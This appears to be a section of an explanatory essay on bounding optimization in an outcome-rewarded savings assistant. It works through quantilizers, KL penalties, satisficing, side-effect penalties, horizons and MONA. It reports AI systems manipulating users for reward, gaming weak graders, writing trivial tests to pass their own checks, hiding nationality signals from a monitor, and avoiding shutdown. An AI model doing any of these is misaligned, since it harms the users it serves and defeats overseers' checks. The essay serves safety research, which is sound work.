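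The Article 5 prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. They remain in force after this year's revision of the Act. The revision adds two prohibitions to Article 5, both applicable from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* by the law firm Abreu Advogados. These concern sexual and intimate material, not steering.

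The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

In its guidelines, the European Commission reads the ban as covering unintended manipulation, unless it is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate precautions. One example is systems that learn manipulative techniques because these "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. An assistant that learned to manipulate users from an outcome reward would seem to be in the same position. Another example is a well-being chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. The ban would apply if it exploited users' vulnerabilities and got some of them to exercise without rest or water, with a foreseeable risk of heart attacks.

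Most of what happens to Dana would probably fall short of significant harm, because steering leaves her only slightly worse off by her own standards while her bank balance grows. The European Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, and places it outside the ban because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. The Commission doesn't say whether users in this example agreed to the techniques, though its guidelines mention explicit consent for psychological treatment carried out under medical law. So outside medicine, a good result may be enough to avoid the ban. This test is lenient for outcome-rewarded assistants, because their developers can point to an improved outcome.

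Consent matters more when a provider claims that its system only persuades people. According to the European Commission, a system that persuades people is transparent about its objectives and how it works, gives them accurate information and leaves them free to choose. A developer that doesn't know how its assistant influences people would struggle to meet that description.

Other rules may protect Dana better. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits significantly harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission thinks over-indebtedness can qualify, and the rule doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. Under that law, even accurate information can be misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision,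 so the law might cover the one-sided warning about Dana's fare.

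## Limiting how hard the assistant optimizes

The assistant earns 9.94 for taking over Dana's decisions and 7.0 for informing her evenly, but a developer doesn't have to train a system to seek the highest possible reward. *Bounded optimization* is any method that stops a system from pushing its reward as high as it can. The developer accepts a lower reward in the hope of avoiding the behaviour that only the highest rewards require.

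Most of these methods begin from a *starting policy*, the assistant's behavior before anyone trains it on outcomes. Suppose Dana's assistant starts by informing her even-handedly 90% of the time, steering her 7% of the time, restricting her options 2% and taking over 1%. Its average reward is then 7.21, and her expected own value is 10.93.

### Choosing at random from the best-scoring actions

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the starting policy by expected reward and picks at random from the top share $q$. If $q$ is 1, it behaves exactly like the starting policy, and as $q$ approaches zero, it behaves more like an ordinary maximizer.

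At $q = 0.1$, Dana's assistant picks from the best-scoring tenth of what it would have done anyway. Steering, restricting and taking over make up exactly that tenth, so the assistant never simply informs her. It steers her 70% of the time, restricts her options 20% of the time and takes over the other 10%.

A quantilizer does limit how much worse things can get. Let $D(a)$ be the chance of action $a$ under the starting policy and $Q(a)$ its chance under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the top share and scaling up the rest makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a) \leq D(a)/q$. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

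$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the starting policy. If harm is what Dana loses compared with even-handed information, her average loss is 0.0698 under the starting policy and 0.698 under the quantilizer. This is the full tenfold increase that the bound allows, because all the harmful actions are in the top tenth.

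The bound is much more useful against rare disasters. Suppose one message in a million persuades a user to stop buying medicine, which raises their savings. A maximizer would send that message every time if it scored highest, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would send it at most once in 100,000 conversations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. In Dana's case, by contrast, one message in ten is bad, and ranking messages by savings puts the bad ones at the top.

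MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the bound applies only to a single choice. Suppose a plan to lock Dana's money away takes three particular steps, each with a 1% chance under the starting policy, so the whole plan has a one in a million chance. If the assistant quantilizes each step separately, every step can become ten times as likely, and the plan's chance can rise to one in a thousand.

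### Harms and benefits that the score leaves out

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an action's true worth into a part that the reward measures and a hidden part. Quantilizing has the best guarantee when the hidden part can be very bad but not very good. If the hidden part can be very good but only slightly bad, either full optimization or imitating the starting policy has the best guarantee. If it can be extreme in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

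Unmeasured benefits are a problem because they can offset unmeasured harms in an average, which hides the harms. The starting policy might sometimes frighten Dana and sometimes help her patch up a quarrel with her brother, and do more good than harm overall. Her savings balance doesn't measure the reconciliation, so a quantilizer could drop the helpful conversations and keep the frightening ones.

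Carey also tried the method in three simple games with badly chosen scores. In one, a simulated hopper earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize those points leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with agents that just imitated human players, a quantilizer using the top 1% of human attempts did much better with the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including the only one where the theory's guarantee applied.

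### Penalizing distance from the starting policy

A *KL penalty* is far more common in practice. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that training from human feedback typically includes this penalty because a policy that only maximizes a learned reward may exploit its errors. The developer trains the new policy $\pi$ to maximize

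$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each action's original chance by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is constant, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence.

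For Dana, a penalty with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the weight of taking over by about 19 relative to informing, since $e^{2.94}$ is about 18.9:

| Method | Informs | Steers | Restricts | Takes over | Expected reward | Expected own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 7.21 | 10.93 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 5$ | 85% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 7.31 | 10.90 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.5$ | 80% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 7.42 | 10.86 |
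| KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 50% | 23% | 16% | 10% | 8.17 | 10.61 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.1$ | 0% | 70% | 20% | 10% | 9.09 | 10.30 |
| Full optimization | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.94 | 10.02 |

Every method in the table does better for Dana than full optimization but worse than leaving the assistant alone. The weaker settings do little harm because they don't change much.

The two methods differ most when a rare action has a very large reward. Suppose a bug in the savings record earns the assistant 30 points, and the starting policy triggers it one time in a million. With $\beta = 1$, the KL-penalized assistant would trigger it more than 99.9% of the time, because $e^{23}$ is nearly ten billion. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ would trigger it at most once in 100,000. A developer who uses a KL penalty should therefore also cap the reward.

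### What the penalty measures

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) says that a KL penalty "bounds how much the policy changes, not the direction of that change." At $\beta = 1$, the assistant's behaviour in the table has a divergence of about 0.58 from the starting policy. If the starting policy greets Dana by name in 56% of conversations, an assistant that always does so has the same divergence, so the penalty is the same for the greeting as for interfering with her choices.

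Recent experiments give little reason to rely on the penalty alone. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a small Llama model on grades from another language model and used a stronger model to check the results. The trained models exploited the weaker grader in similar ways with no KL penalty and at all four strengths tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. A much stronger penalty might have prevented this, but it would also have left less room for learning.

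*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a different penalty did better than a KL penalty across several experiments and kept models from fooling an automated judge of mathematical answers. It discourages the model from settling where small changes to its parameters would sharply change the expected reward, because learned rewards tend to be less accurate there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the penalty measures how sensitive the reward is, not whether it is correct, and that the theory linking the two needs fairly special assumptions.

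This remedy seems a poor fit for Dana's case. An unreliable reward model may be more accurate in some places than others, so it helps to steer training towards the more accurate ones. Her savings balance is accurate everywhere, but wherever training is steered, the balance leaves out what the flight is worth to her.

Developers can also suppress a known bad behaviour directly. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that under a KL penalty, a fully trained model must give up some average return to make bad outputs less likely. For Dana's assistant, the loss is small. At $\beta = 1$, its best score after subtracting the penalty is 7.59. Ruling out takeovers lowers that to 7.48, and ruling out steering and restriction as well lowers it to 6.89. But to rule out all three behaviours, a developer must first be able to recognise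 them reliably, which is most of the problem.

### Stopping at a target

*Satisficing* means looking for an action that is good enough instead of the best one. If the target is an expected reward of 7, informing Dana evenly meets it, so the assistant has no reason to steer her. But steering her, which has an expected reward of 8.8, also meets the target, so a chatbot that already steers 7% of the time could continue. If the target is 8, informing her evenly no longer meets it, and the assistant has to interfere.

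The developer observes only what Dana does, not the expected reward. Suppose the assistant passes if she saves in at least five months out of ten. It passes 62% of the time with balanced information and 99% of the time with steering, so it again has an incentive to steer. Averaging over many users weakens that incentive. With 10,000 users like Dana, an assistant that gives everyone balanced information would almost never fall below an average reward of 6.9, so if the pass mark were 6.9, it would have almost nothing to gain by steering.

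The right target also changes with people's lives. If Dana's parent becomes ill and she saves only 30% of the time after balanced information, the assistant earns 5.8. A target of 7 for her alone would require it to talk her out of two in every seven visits. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* describes a similar pattern among teachers whom a school pays for passing a threshold. Good teachers can pass without teaching to the test, so the weaker ones are left with a reason to do it. Similarly, Dana's assistant would leave steady savers alone and press the people with the most reason to spend.

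An older objection is that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer, because maximizing is an effective way to reach a target. For example, Dana's assistant could hand her accounts to a more aggressive app. MIRI argues in its summary that a quantilizer can avoid this if its starting policy rarely hands over control.

### Penalizing side effects

A developer could also let the assistant pursue a high reward but charge it for changing the world along the way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure such changes by what the agent could still achieve afterwards. They give it a set of extra goals, which can be random, and compare its ability to reach them after an action $a$ with its ability after doing nothing, $\varnothing$:

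$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i$ is how well the agent could do at extra goal $i$ from then on, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The method is called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals made an agent walk around a crate instead of pushing it into a corner where it would be stuck. Breaking something usually makes many goals harder to achieve, so the designer doesn't have to list everything worth protecting.

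The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases. If it covered only decreases, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to reach almost any goal.

But the formula measures the agent's abilities, not Dana's. Suppose her assistant's two extra goals are to have her spare money in savings and to have it pay for a flight this week, and at first it could achieve either. Locking the money away for 30 days rules out the flight, so the penalty is $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 6$, restriction earns $9.7 - 3 = 6.7$, less than informing her earns. If the assistant instead moves the money into an ordinary savings account and could move it back tomorrow, it loses almost no ability, so the penalty is close to zero. Taking over then still earns close to 9.94, and steering still earns 8.8.

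The developer could measure Dana's abilities instead, but that would be a return to empowerment, which has its own difficulties with steering. Turner and colleagues also found that a simple version of their method missed effects that take several steps to appear, and they suggest comparing longer predicted futures. The simple version could miss the effect of a story about early retirement, for example, because a single story changes very little on the day Dana reads it.

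### Shortening the horizon

An assistant that gets credit for only the next month of Dana's life has no reason to spend that month on a plan that pays off in the spring. Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons make influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two sides by separating three effects:

- **A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible.** A system can't learn a ten-step plan if training only looks five steps ahead.
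- **It can make influence worthwhile.** Changing someone takes time, and the benefits need time to exceed that cost.
- **It can reveal the costs of influence.** Clickbait gets a click today, but people who feel cheated stop trusting the recommendations.

They prove a theorem about the second effect. Suppose a person can be in one of two states, and a system can move them permanently from the first to the second. The reward at each moment is the person's rating at that moment. If the long-run average rating can be higher after the change than the best average without it, the system has an incentive to cause the change, provided the horizon is long enough.

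Making Dana thrifty yields more reward than steering her choices only from the third month on, so a two-month horizon removes the incentive to make her thrifty. But even over a single month, the assistant gets more reward by steering her choices than by informing her.

Suppose a different user, Sam, saves 80% of the time in the first month of steering and then loses trust, so that his chance of saving falls to 30% for good. Over $n$ months, steering him once earns $8.8 + 5.8(n-1)$ and informing him earns $7n$, so steering earns more only over one or two months. Lengthening the horizon from two months to three would protect Sam from being steered but give the assistant a reason to change what Dana wants. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

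### Judging plans in advance

A short horizon normally produces a short-sighted assistant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to avoid this by letting an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. After each action, the system gets

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is any immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training uses only this sum, and nothing that happens afterwards. Someone would read the assistant's message to Dana and judge whether it is likely to help her over the coming year, but her balance in June would never reach training.

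In a causal influence diagram, this removes the path from the assistant's message through the user's later choices to the assistant's reward. The assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the immediate result and the overseer's approval, but not on anything later.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, among other systems. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned points for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

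In another task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made the loan decision from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. It described one applicant's finances more doubtfully when the researchers changed her nationality from Welsh to English. With MONA, nationality didn't affect the model's decisions.

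The protection depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a frozen copy of the model went on to decide, the hidden signals came back. They rank several sources of approval by safety, and four of them translate to Dana's assistant as follows:

| What the approval is based on | What the assistant could gain from |
|---|---|
| An adviser's own prediction of how useful a message will be | Messages that look helpful to the adviser |
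| A prediction market on her savings | Pressure that traders expect to work |
| The choices of a simulated Dana | Whatever moves the simulation |
| Her real savings | Everything it could gain from before |

The value model that Anderson and colleagues suggest would probably behave like the prediction market. If it has learned from earlier users that pressure tends to come before deposits, it will rate pressure highly.

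### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't address undesirable behaviour that takes only one step, such as flattery. A one-sided warning about the fare is a single message, so training will reinforce it if the overseer thinks it sounds prudent. MONA is better suited to restriction and tampering, which tend to take several steps.

The assistant also stops learning from what happens to people, which was the point of rewarding outcomes. If advisers wrongly believe that stern reminders help users save, the assistant will learn to send them, and will keep sending them even if users' savings don't improve. It could also miss good advice that works for reasons nobody foresaw. Farquhar and colleagues compare such advice to a famous move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game turned out. The researchers prove that MONA would lose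 nothing if the overseer's foresight were perfect. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

This puts Farquhar and colleagues at odds with Liang and colleagues, whose shopping chatbot gave better advice when its raters saw the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues answer that judging advice in hindsight encourages longer schemes, and that judging it by foresight, with better oversight, is safer for very capable systems. Both could be right about different assistants. The shopping chatbot had few ways to corrupt the result, but an assistant that can move Dana's money and choose when to survey her has many more. A company could still use her results to evaluate the assistant and correct its advisers, as long as people decide what to change. That would be slower, and if the company released whichever version produced the highest savings, it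 would bring back the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied.

### Where the starting policy comes from

Most of these limits rest on the intuition that harmful strategies take more searching to find than helpful ones. That may be true of falsifying bank records, but it isn't true of steering, which Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned within a few rounds of ordinary training. Limiting optimization also restricts rare good ideas along with rare tricks. If 1% of the assistant's replies find a cheaper fare that lets Dana fly and save, a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ can raise that to 10% at most. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects that optimizing less strongly will significantly reduce performance and doubts that it will be cost-effective.

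The limits also weaken if the developer keeps resetting the reference. Suppose it retrains the assistant every quarter with $\beta = 1$ and measures distance from the latest version. Three rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta = 1/3$, and the assistant then informs Dana less than 1% of the time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ always takes over after two rounds. Resetting the reference can help when the reward model is inaccurate, as it did in the experiments with gradient regularization, but keeping the original reference would be safer for Dana's assistant.

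Improving the starting policy helps Dana more than tuning the limit. If careful training on conduct reduced each kind of interference to a tenth of its original rate, the assistant would start by informing her 99% of the time. It would then inform her 90% of the time instead of never under a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, and about 92% of the time instead of 50% under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$.

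*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a KL-penalized policy can't do anything to which the starting policy gives zero probability, and the same is true of a quantilizer. This won't eliminate steering, because language models give nearly every sentence some small probability. But if the assistant has no access to Dana's accounts, it can't make transfers, however large the reward for making them.
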